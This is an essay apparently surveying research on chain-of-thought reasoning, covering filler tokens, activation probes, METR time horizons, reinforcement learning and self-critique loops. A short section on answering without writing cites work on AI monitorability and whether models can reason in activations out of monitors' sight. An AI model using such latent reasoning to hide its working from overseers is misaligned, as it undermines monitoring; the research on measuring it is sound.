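Some larger models have since gained this ability without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, told models to answer fairly easy competition problems immediately, but put a count from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer. This raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51%. Dots, mock Latin and stating the problem five times worked about as well. The effect varies a lot between models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed no measurable gain on arithmetic. Counting cut Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score from 53% to 32%, while ten copies of the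 problem raised it to 68%.

With 12,000 tokens for reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems. Filler therefore improved its score about an eighth as much as writing out its reasoning did.

Brauer and colleagues found larger gains on short systems of equations. A simple example would be to find 3da − 79, given ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21. Here da is 81, so the answer is 164. With filler, DeepSeek V3 went from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2, another open model, from 18% to 36%. Filler placed before the question didn't help on their tasks. That makes sense if the model uses the extra positions to work on the question, because positions before the question can't draw on it.

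They then looked for the middle value in DeepSeek's activations. Multiplying an activation by the table that normally produces the output scores shows which tokens it most resembles, and the middle value often appeared at the dots. To test whether the model used this value, they copied the stored numbers at the dots from one run into another run with a different middle value. The first run's answer rose from about 236th to 15th in the second run's ranking of possible answers. The second run's answer changed in 35% of cases but became the first run's answer in only 6%. So the model keeps intermediate results in its activations at the dots, and these results don't appear in the text.

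With dots, the successive values appeared at successively higher layers, much as they do when the model answers in one pass. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This was a visual comparison on one task, but the pattern is what we would expect if dots spread a single pass over more positions and written steps start a new pass from a finished result.

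### Cutting and damaging the chain

Lanham and colleagues also cut off chains of thought after each sentence and asked the model for an answer straight away. The chain changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. The difference makes sense because the model could answer 82% to 96% of the science questions without writing out any reasoning, but only 28% of the algebra problems.

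Planting mistakes in the reasoning gave similar results. In one question, 30% of an imaginary people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly worked out that 7.2% of the people own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it went on to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%. The model was evidently using the text it had written. But written reasoning can change a model's answers without making them much more accurate. On a set of logic questions, it changed the answer more often than on any other set except algebra, yet raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

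Newer models seem to reach the right answer even when their written reasoning is damaged. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata took problems that all their models had solved and interrupted the reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. They altered it in one of seven ways, such as adding a false fact, a wrong step, random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia, and let the model continue eight times. Most of the nine open models still reached the right answer in most continuations on nearly every problem.

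The models did respond to the altered text, however. After a false claim about multiplying by 9, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem. About 15% of the sentences in these chains ordinarily expressed doubt, but the share jumped after an alteration and returned to normal within about five sentences. Recovery also took extra writing. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph made the chains of QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba, 167% longer on average. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the text was an afterthought, since the model may have read the mistake and corrected it.

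Paraphrasing was the most consistently harmful change, even though it preserved the meaning. When a second model paraphrased the chain so far, it removed most of the expressions of doubt. The original model then continued in the same confident style, and accuracy fell. Several models' chains shrank by about 60%. Lanham and colleagues had found that paraphrasing made almost no difference, but their chains averaged four sentences, which leaves little room for checking. Long chains seem to contain cues to stop and check as well as intermediate results, and neither finding is evidence of a secret code in the wording.

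If the written state is in the words, another model should be able to continue from it. Von Recum and colleagues tested this by handing partial chains of reasoning to a different model 30% of the way through, after an alteration. QwQ-32B continued chains begun by a 1.5-billion-parameter model and got most continuations right on 97% of the problems, compared with 99% for its own chains. The small model did so on 67% with QwQ's chains and 65% with its own. The text was clearly legible to a different model, but how much it contributed is harder to say, because both models could already solve these problems from scratch.

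### Training on another maze's steps

The result that fits the working-memory account least well comes from an experiment with mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example listed the steps of A*, a standard search method, before giving the path. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the one with the lowest total of distance travelled and estimated distance to go. In a second set of examples, the researchers paired every maze with the search steps from a different maze.

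A model trained on paths alone solved 10% of new mazes. A model also trained on the correct search steps solved 79.9%, and one trained with each maze's steps swapped for another maze's solved 83.3%. The swapped-step model never wrote a valid search for the maze it was given. After reinforcement learning, it solved 99.5% of mazes, and the correct-step model solved 89.6%. A second pair of models trained on cave-like mazes, which can contain loops. On another cave-like type that this pair hadn't trained on, the swapped-step model solved 95.4% and the correct-step model 62.1%. Even models trained on correct steps sometimes found a valid path after an invalid search.

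The written search can't have been holding the results here. It may have been filler that gave the model many extra positions at which to work on the real maze. Or the steps may have helped during training regardless of which maze they described. Accuracy fell when only some of the examples had swapped steps, and recovered as the share of swapped examples approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues take this to mean that consistency in the training text matters more than correctness, and *Position* (2025), an essay against treating such text as thought, suggests the same.

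That conclusion is too broad to apply to other tasks. The models in He and colleagues' study failed on the five-object problem when they wrote only every second arrangement, even though they had extra tokens and a perfectly consistent format. A maze solver also writes its path one move at a time, and each move is fed back in at the first layer, so the solver may do part of its working in the answer itself. Still, the maze result shows that search steps can greatly raise accuracy without being steps towards the answer.

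### How early the answer appears

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the afterthought account more directly. For 12 kinds of task, they trained small add-on networks, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its activations at each point in the chain of thought.

One was parity, in which the model must determine whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. The prompt contained the whole list, so the model could in principle have computed the answer before writing anything. But when Qwen3-32B had one digit left to count, the probe was right 51% of the time, no better than chance. After the last digit, it was right 94% of the time. A smaller model that Xu and colleagues had trained on these tasks showed the same jump. When the task was to determine whether two points lie on the same loop of arrows, the answer likewise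 appeared only after the model had written out a full path or loop.

The results differed for questions of general knowledge and common sense. The probe beat guessing within the first few tokens, so the activations already partly indicated an answer. But the probe was less accurate than the same model answering with no chain of thought, which suggests that this early answer was more tentative than final.

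Other probes tested for a plan of the text itself. In the specially trained model, the correct token was among a probe's top five predictions more than half the time for the next two tokens, and less often for later ones. The early activations also predicted the length of the reasoning poorly, except on tasks where it simply followed the length of the input.

A probe can miss information in a form it hasn't learned to decode, so a failed prediction doesn't prove that the answer was absent. The sudden jump on parity makes such a miss less likely, since the same kind of probe decoded the answer easily one digit later.

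### Absorbing the steps

Written steps can also help a model learn a task and then become unnecessary. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced a training method that gradually removes the written steps, which Bai and colleagues later used to train their two-layer multiplier. With this method, the 12-layer GPT-2 learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing out the 246-token chain of steps used at the start of training. Ordinary training on questions and answers gave 0% accuracy.

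Removing tokens from the start of the chain worked much better than removing them from the end. Deng and colleagues suspect that early steps are easier to internalize because the model can spread that work over the positions of the question, while a late step depends on earlier ones and has only a few positions left before the answer. Training was also unstable. When they removed tokens too quickly, the model's accuracy collapsed and didn't recover, and of two runs that differed only in their random starting point, one succeeded and one failed.

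The method also had limits. With 11-digit numbers, GPT-2 couldn't absorb the whole chain, but with part of it still written, it was over 70% accurate at four times the speed. On school word problems, the larger Mistral 7B scored 51% after absorbing its steps, compared with 68% when it wrote them out and 38% when it had never trained on steps. It therefore kept a little under half of the benefit of the written steps. *SIM-CoT* (2025), one later attempt to close this gap, trains each hidden step separately, which makes the training more stable.

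Even so, GPT-2's success with nine digits shows that a model may not need to write out a method, even one that is long when written in full. The 246 tokens described far more steps than GPT-2 has layers, but many of those steps didn't depend on one another, and the model learned to do them in parallel.

### Which account fits which task

The afterthought account is only partly true, even for questions that the model can answer outright, such as school science. Xu and colleagues let Qwen3-32B skip its chain of thought whenever the probe was confident from the first few tokens. The model skipped it on 16% of common-sense questions and 12% of those on a broad exam, with almost no loss of accuracy. The probe was never confident enough on parity. For the remaining questions, either the early leaning was weak or the probe couldn't detect it.

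Extra computation plausibly explains the results on problems whose parts can be worked on in parallel, such as searching a list for three matching items, and on chains of steps short enough for the model's layers to complete, such as a pair of equations. It may also explain the maze results, though training effects could account for part of them. On competition mathematics, filler helps, but much less than writing out the reasoning.

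Working memory is the only account that fits tasks with many steps where each step needs the result of the one before, such as parity, the five-object problem and the harder algebra. In these tasks, the answer changes when the text does, or it can't be found in the activations until the text is nearly complete.

How much a model relies on its written reasoning depends on the model as much as the task. On seven of Lanham and colleagues' eight question sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, larger models also relied on their text less, and all the models relied on it less when there were fewer numbers to add. A stronger model may therefore write out the same sum in the same words without needing them, so the text is a less certain guide to how the model reached its answer.

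## How far writing extends a model, measured

Writing lets a model do some tasks it otherwise couldn't, but hardly helps with others. Researchers often measure the overall effect by how long a person would need for the hardest tasks the model can do, either when it must answer immediately or when it may write, run code and correct itself.

### The time horizon

In March 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed measuring a model by its 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the time people typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The time the model takes doesn't count. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023.

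METR's tasks come from software engineering, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and a program scores each result. The version that Nguyen and Fithian analysed has 228 tasks. Typically, about four engineers attempted each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure for those.

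Each AI then attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance that the AI completes a task that takes people t minutes. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β sets how much its odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. At the 50% horizon the left side is zero, so t = 2^(α/β). For example, if α is 3 and β is 0.6, the horizon is 2⁵, or 32 minutes. The same AI would complete 86% of four-minute tasks and 14% of tasks that take a little over four hours. Its 80% horizon would be six and a half minutes.

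The formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AIs. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Errors in the human times also affect the horizons, but they change the level more than the growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Doubling all the human times, for example, would double every model's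 horizon but leave the growth rate unchanged. The growth rate could still be wrong if stronger engineers worked on the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler had no data to check.

### Answering at once

To measure a model's time horizon when it can't write out its reasoning, researchers tell it to answer immediately. Greenblatt did this in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (December 2025), using fairly easy competition problems. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and this horizon had been doubling about every nine months among leading models.

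Nobody had timed people on these problems, so Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5, this time with reasoning switched on, to estimate how long a typical AIME participant would need for each. If its estimates were all half the true times, the true horizon would be seven minutes. The model may also give a problem a longer estimate because it is hard for models, which would make the curve look tidier than it would with real human times.

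A year later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured a much higher figure. The study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), draws on tests of leading models before their release. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The best model AISI had previously tested reached about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of the problems' difficulty, and students' actual times might differ. Still, at Greenblatt's rate of growth, the horizon would have risen to only about 9 minutes by then.

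*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) separately tests the same model on a wider range of tasks and shows how uncertain such estimates are. Of its 37 sets of tasks, 31 require a single-token answer. They include arithmetic, chess puzzles, exam questions and logic problems. Astra scored at least 98% on ten sets. The curve is hard to fit when a model rarely fails, and the fit to the single-token sets put the horizon at 2.5 hours with no useful upper limit.

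To get a more plausible figure, the researchers added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks, from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This gave a horizon of about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Adding only one imaginary set gave about an hour. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, but this range depends heavily on tasks that nobody has run. In the 19-minute fit, Astra's 80% horizon was a minute and a half, so it can fail quite short tasks.

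Astra's horizon varied widely around this average, depending on the kind of task. It was around 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle similar to sudoku, and about 24 minutes on competition mathematics, with an interval from 17 to 41 minutes. AISI's figure of 40 minutes is near the top of that interval, and the post also mentions an AISI estimate of 30 minutes. Astra answered 77% of the same mathematics problems correctly, compared with 39% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5, so the improvement doesn't depend on how one fits the curve.

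### Remembering or working out

Competition problems and their solutions are easy to find online, and models train on much of the internet. A model that has memorised an answer can give it at once and score the same as if it had worked it out. Memory can also help less obviously, for example if the model has seen the same problem with different numbers.

Filler offers a partial check on whether a model computes its answers or remembers them, because a model that knows an answer by heart shouldn't benefit from reading a row of numbers first. Greenblatt found in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that the gain for Opus 4.5 was very unlikely to be chance (p = 4 × 10⁻⁷). Filler raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by up to 12 percentage points, and those extra answers came from computation. The check can't separate memory from computation in the 77% of problems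 that Astra got right without filler.

Tasks with many possible combinations are harder to memorise. One set in the wider test requires a chain of lookups, where each result determines the next. Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without mistakes, while GPT-5.5 got 63% of that set right. It seems safe to conclude that Astra can do several dependent steps in its activations, even if some of its mathematics score comes from memory.

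Another possible flaw is that the model might reason in hidden text before it answers. The researchers checked for this in their 71,000 filler runs, and the count of hidden reasoning tokens was zero in every run. But the count wouldn't show whether a model feeds activations back through its own layers, as Hashim reports Astra does. If that report is right, Astra's score still shows how much it can do without writing, but this is more than an ordinary single pass would allow.

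### With writing and tools

METR's main tests let a model reason at length, run commands, read the results and try again. Under these conditions, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers. Less than three months later, its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warns in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* against taking the 12-hour figure literally, since its interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of METR's tasks were that long, and the human times for long tasks were more often guesses. Cotra had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year.

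METR has since added longer tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers a program can check. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. They estimate that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or increase about tenfold in a year.

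The estimated growth rate depends on the tasks and years covered. Kwa and colleagues originally found a doubling every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, partly because the new tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

Models also do worse when success is hard to check. METR asked them to design new tests for AI models, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at this kind of work too. On the test-design task, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below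 the bar" a year earlier.

### Why the horizons don't divide

It is tempting to divide the horizon with writing by the horizon without it and call the result the contribution of writing. These are the figures one would use, along with one from *WeirdML Time Horizons* (2026), which applies METR's idea to a set of unusual machine-learning tasks:

| Model | What it may do | Tasks | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
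| Claude Opus 4.5 | Answer only | Easy competition mathematics | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Write and use tools | METR's software tasks | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Answer only | Competition mathematics | About 40 minutes |
| Best public models, November 2026 | Write and use tools | METR's newer tasks | Up to 27 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Write and use tools | METR's software tasks | About 12 hours |
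| Claude Opus 4.6 | Write and use tools | WeirdML | About 38 hours |

The division gives 83 for Opus 4.5 and about 40 for the leading models a year later, but a change of tasks can account for a good part of any such ratio. The two rows for Opus 4.6 differ by a factor of three, though both include writing. GPT-4's time horizon is 4 minutes on METR's tasks and 24 minutes on WeirdML, a factor of six. The drop from 83 to about 40 therefore may not mean that writing came to matter half as much.

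The tasks differ in kind as well as difficulty. A competition problem is a few lines long and has a short answer. A software task can require reading unfamiliar code, editing several files and waiting for a program to finish. A model that may output only one token can't do such a task, however well it reasons, so METR's tasks have no meaningful horizon without writing. When a model uses tools, results such as a failed test also give it new information, so some of the gain comes from the computer it is working on.

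The human times aren't equivalent either. METR mostly timed professional engineers, while the mathematics figures are estimates for students. The 40-minute estimate is also for a student working on paper, so it is a fair measure of how hard the problem is but not of how long anyone could reason in their head.

### The same tasks with and without writing

A fairer comparison gives one model the same questions with and without written reasoning. On Greenblatt's competition problems, writing out its reasoning doubled Opus 4.5's score to about 90%. This probably understates the effect of writing, because the model can't score much higher on these problems even though it might solve much harder ones.

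The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, has results for a large model with a switch for long reasoning. When the switch is off, the model can still write brief steps in its answer, so the numbers compare short working with long working:

| Test | Long reasoning off | Long reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 24.7% | 81.5% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 35.3% | 70.7% |
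| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 62.9% | 71.1% |

The gain is far smaller on the science questions, which often depend mostly on knowing the relevant facts. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, which combined results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models. Writing out steps raised the average score from 45.5% to 56.9% on mathematics, logic and symbol manipulation, but only from 56.1% to 56.8% on everything else. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, nearly all of the improvement came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

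These are older models, and newer ones can do more without writing. Without writing, Astra gets 89% on the GPQA Diamond questions, up from 64% for GPT-5.5. Written reasoning can't add much to that score, so the test may no longer show what writing contributes for the newest models.

### Returns to longer reasoning

Where long reasoning helps, the gains shrink fairly regularly as the reasoning gets longer. OpenAI's announcement of o1 plotted the model's accuracy on the AIME against the computation it used while answering. With computation on a logarithmic scale, the points lay close to a straight line, so each doubling added roughly the same number of percentage points. At that rate, a model that gains five points when its reasoning grows from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens would need another 2,000 tokens for the next five points, and 4,000 more for the five after that.

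A curve like this would appear if the problems in a test varied widely in how much working they need, with about as many needing 1,000 to 2,000 tokens as 2,000 to 4,000. Each doubling of the token budget would then let the model solve about the same number of additional problems. The line has to flatten eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) lengthened their 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning by suppressing the end marker when the model was about to stop and adding the word "Wait". This raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of 30. Further repetitions stopped helping and could send the model into loops instead of useful reasoning.

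Filler also shows diminishing returns, though the model reads those tokens and doesn't write them. On competition mathematics without reasoning, Astra's gains were:

| Filler tokens | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 9.5 |
| 500 | 12.4 |
| 1,000 | 11.6 |

The gain levels off somewhere between 100 and 500 tokens, which fits the earlier evidence that filler adds only parallel computation. On a numerical strategy task from the same tests, ten filler tokens lowered Astra's accuracy by 14 points.

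A developer can also use extra computation to run more attempts instead of longer ones. OpenAI reported that o1's score on the AIME rose from 74% to 83% when it took the most common answer from 64 attempts, which used 64 times the computation. With 1,000 attempts and a separately trained scorer to choose among them, o1 reached 93%. Repeated attempts add no serial depth, because each one starts again from the question.

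### When longer reasoning hurts

Hard problems tend to produce long answers, so a higher error rate among a model's long answers doesn't show that the extra length caused the errors. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) separates length from difficulty in two ways. It sets different reasoning budgets for the same questions, and it compares longer and shorter responses that a model gave to the same question without a set budget.

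Some of the questions were trivial except for a distraction. One was how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange, with a 61% probability that the apple is a Red Delicious. The answer is two. The Claude models tested got such questions wrong more often when they reasoned for longer, apparently because they kept trying to use the irrelevant number. OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distractions better, but tended to treat a question as a famous puzzle when it only resembled one.

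Another task was to predict students' grades from details of their lives. When models reasoned only briefly, they relied mainly on hours of study, the best predictor. When they reasoned longer, some gave extra weight to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted grades less well. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt largely corrected this. On logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, longer reasoning sometimes led models to check possibilities without focus, and their accuracy fell.

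These tasks were built to expose the problem, so they don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. The results also come from 2025 models. But they do show that extra text can do harm. An irrelevant idea, once written, stays in the context window along with the useful ones. Over longer runs, mistakes can build up in the same way.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

The models that gain most from long reasoning were trained with reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

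The usual way to test this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice researchers draw n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. They then calculate the chance that a random choice of k attempts includes a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

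C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The average over all the problems gives the model's score.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves each of them 5% of the time. Afterwards it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 45%, but its pass@100, the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 100 attempts, has fallen from 99.4% to 50%.

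In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported real curves that cross like this. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one set of programming problems, training raised pass@1 from 23.8% to 28.1%, but with 128 attempts per problem, the original model solved about 50% and the trained model 42.8%. The trained models' solutions also had low perplexity under the original models, which means the original models predicted them well. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but had somewhat narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Training on text from a stronger model, by contrast, enabled models to solve new problems.

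One objection to pass@k is that it rewards lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read some of the original models' solutions. For most of the hard problems they checked, at least one correct answer had sound reasoning behind it. But Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, used another model to check the reasoning on a larger scale and counted an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the original on recent AIME problems even with 1,024 attempts. Their result depends on the checking model, which can make mistakes.

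Another reply is that the training was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some of the puzzles that the original model failed however many times it tried. It improved most on tasks where the original model was weakest. On tasks the original model already did well, longer training added little to what it could solve with many attempts, which agrees with Yue and colleagues.

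Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented functions that rearrange or alter strings of letters, gave them meaningless names, and taught a model what each one did. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model to apply one function to the result of another. Afterwards the model could also apply more functions in a row than it had in this training. Neither reinforcement learning on single functions nor training the model to imitate its own correct solutions to the combined problems had that effect. Because the functions were new, the model couldn't have learned from the internet how to combine them.

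The evidence suggests that short training on familiar kinds of problem mainly makes existing abilities reliable, while longer training, or training that requires a model to combine known steps in new ways, can add new abilities. The ability to combine known steps is important for chains of thought because a long solution often consists of familiar steps in an order the model has never seen.

The distinction also matters less in practice than in theory. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, there is about a 0.1% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts will succeed, and the user still needs a way to recognise the correct answer. Training that raises the success rate to one in two makes the problem solvable in practice, even if the original model could have written the same solution.

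## When a model's criticism of its own work helps

In a self-critique loop, a model tries to judge whether its own answer is correct and uses its criticism to improve a wrong one. Whether this helps depends on how well the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. The loop also has to do better than the simpler method of using the same computation to generate more answers and pick the most common one.

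### Draft, critique, revision and stopping

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes the loop in its simplest form, with one model doing every step. Suppose the task is to write a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n. The model's first draft adds them one at a time. A second prompt contains the task, the draft and an instruction to identify a specific fault and suggest a remedy. The model writes that the code is slow and that the formula n(n+1)/2 would be better. A third prompt contains the task and all the drafts and feedback so far, and the model writes a version that uses the formula. The model then gives feedback on the new version.

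The loop also needs a stopping rule. Self-Refine stops after four rounds, or earlier if the feedback includes a signal that the draft is good enough. The early stop requires the critic to judge drafts as well as give advice. Bad advice can make a good draft worse, and a lenient judgment can end the loop too soon. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) ran a similar loop, called Reflexion, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model judged its own answer correct on all 300 questions, so it never revised anything.

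A model can sometimes catch its own mistakes because checking an answer can be easier than producing one. A separately trained critic has also learned from examples of mistakes that people or other models have marked. A test suite runs the code, and a proof checker applies fixed rules of logic to every line, so their results don't depend on any model's judgement.

### The condition for a gain

The effect of the critic is easiest to calculate if it only accepts or rejects, and the model starts afresh after each rejection. Let p be the chance that a draft is right, a the chance that the critic accepts a right draft, and b the chance that it accepts a wrong one. In each round, the critic accepts a right draft with probability pa and a wrong draft with probability (1 − p)b. Otherwise it rejects the draft, and the next round begins with the same chances as before. The final accuracy is therefore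 the share of acceptances that are right:

accuracy = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The denominator is the chance that a round ends in acceptance, and the average number of drafts is 1 divided by that chance.

Redrafting until a critic accepts the result improves accuracy exactly when the critic is more likely to accept a right draft than a wrong one. Suppose 30% of a model's drafts are right, and the critic accepts 90% of right drafts and 10% of wrong ones. Each draft then has a 27% chance of being right and accepted, and a 7% chance of being wrong and accepted. The accuracy of accepted drafts is therefore 0.27/0.34, or about 79%, and the loop needs about three drafts on average. If the critic instead accepts right and wrong drafts at the same rate, accuracy stays at 30%, whether that rate is 90% or 10%, though at 10% the loop needs ten drafts on average.

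The critic multiplies the odds of a right answer by a/b. In the example, odds of 3 to 7 become 27 to 7. Halving both a and b leaves the accuracy unchanged but doubles the number of drafts needed. A critic can therefore reject many good drafts and still be useful, as long as it accepts few bad ones.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed the verdicts of eight language models on solutions to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On average, these judges accepted 93% of the right solutions and 51% of the wrong ones. The third row below shows what such a critic would achieve with drafts that are right 30% of the time:

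| Drafts that are right | Right drafts accepted | Wrong drafts accepted | Final accuracy | Average number of drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 10% | 79% | 2.9 |
| 30% | 90% | 90% | 30% | 1.1 |
| 30% | 93% | 51% | 44% | 1.6 |
| 30% | 90% | 0% | 100% | 3.7 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1% | 8% | 92 |

The last row illustrates a point from *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of discovery by AI. When right answers are rare, even a small rate of false acceptance can mean that most accepted answers are wrong. A critic that works well on homework can therefore fail on research problems, even if it spots mistakes just as reliably.

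Real loops also limit the number of drafts. Iyengar shows that a limit of N drafts multiplies the accuracy by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s is the chance of acceptance in one round and a run with no accepted draft counts as a failure. In the main example, accuracy is 57% with a limit of three drafts and 78% with a limit of ten. With only one draft, a critic that can only reject cannot raise accuracy. On a set of real software faults, filtering an AI agent's single attempt through a model-based critic lowered the share of faults fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the critic rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second try.

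### When the errors aren't independent

The formula assumes that every new draft is equally likely to be right and that the critic's mistakes are independent from one round to the next, but neither assumption is true in general.

Suppose a model's drafts are right 60% of the time on half the problems and never on the other half, for an average of 30%. With the same critic as before, accuracy is 93% on the first half and zero on the second, or 47% overall, instead of the 79% it would be if all the problems were equally hard. On the impossible problems, the critic rejects nine drafts out of ten, but the model keeps writing new ones until the critic accepts a wrong one. Success rates also vary widely between problems in practice. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, solves competition problems 27% of the time on average. If they were all equally hard, ten attempts would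 include a correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

The critic can also share the drafter's mistakes. If a model has learned a false theorem, it may use the theorem in a proof and accept that step when checking. Suppose the critic always accepts half the wrong drafts because of such shared errors, and still catches 90% of the rest. Then the share of wrong drafts it accepts, b, rises from 0.1 to 0.55, and accuracy falls from 79% to 41%. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using AI models for economic theory, warns that a flawed lemma shared by the proposer and the verifier would go undetected. It adds that a critic's failure to refute a claim doesn't show that the claim is true.

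Asking the critic again removes random errors but not shared ones. If the judges in Iyengar's data made independent mistakes, requiring five acceptances in a row would raise the 44% in the table to about 90%. But a third of the wrong solutions were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong solutions from 50.7% to 53.4%, and final accuracy hardly changed. On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and using nine verdicts raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points.

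### The dispute of 2023

Madaan and colleagues reported that their loop improved results by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks. The gains for GPT-4 varied widely:

| Task | First draft | After self-critique |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Turning a review from positive to negative, or the reverse | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Writing text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
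| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The scores aren't comparable between tasks, since some measure human or model preferences and others measure success rates. But mathematics stands out because its score hardly improved. ChatGPT's feedback on the math problems was "everything looks good" 94% of the time, although only about 75% of its answers were right. Even if it approved every right answer, it must also have approved about three quarters of the wrong ones.

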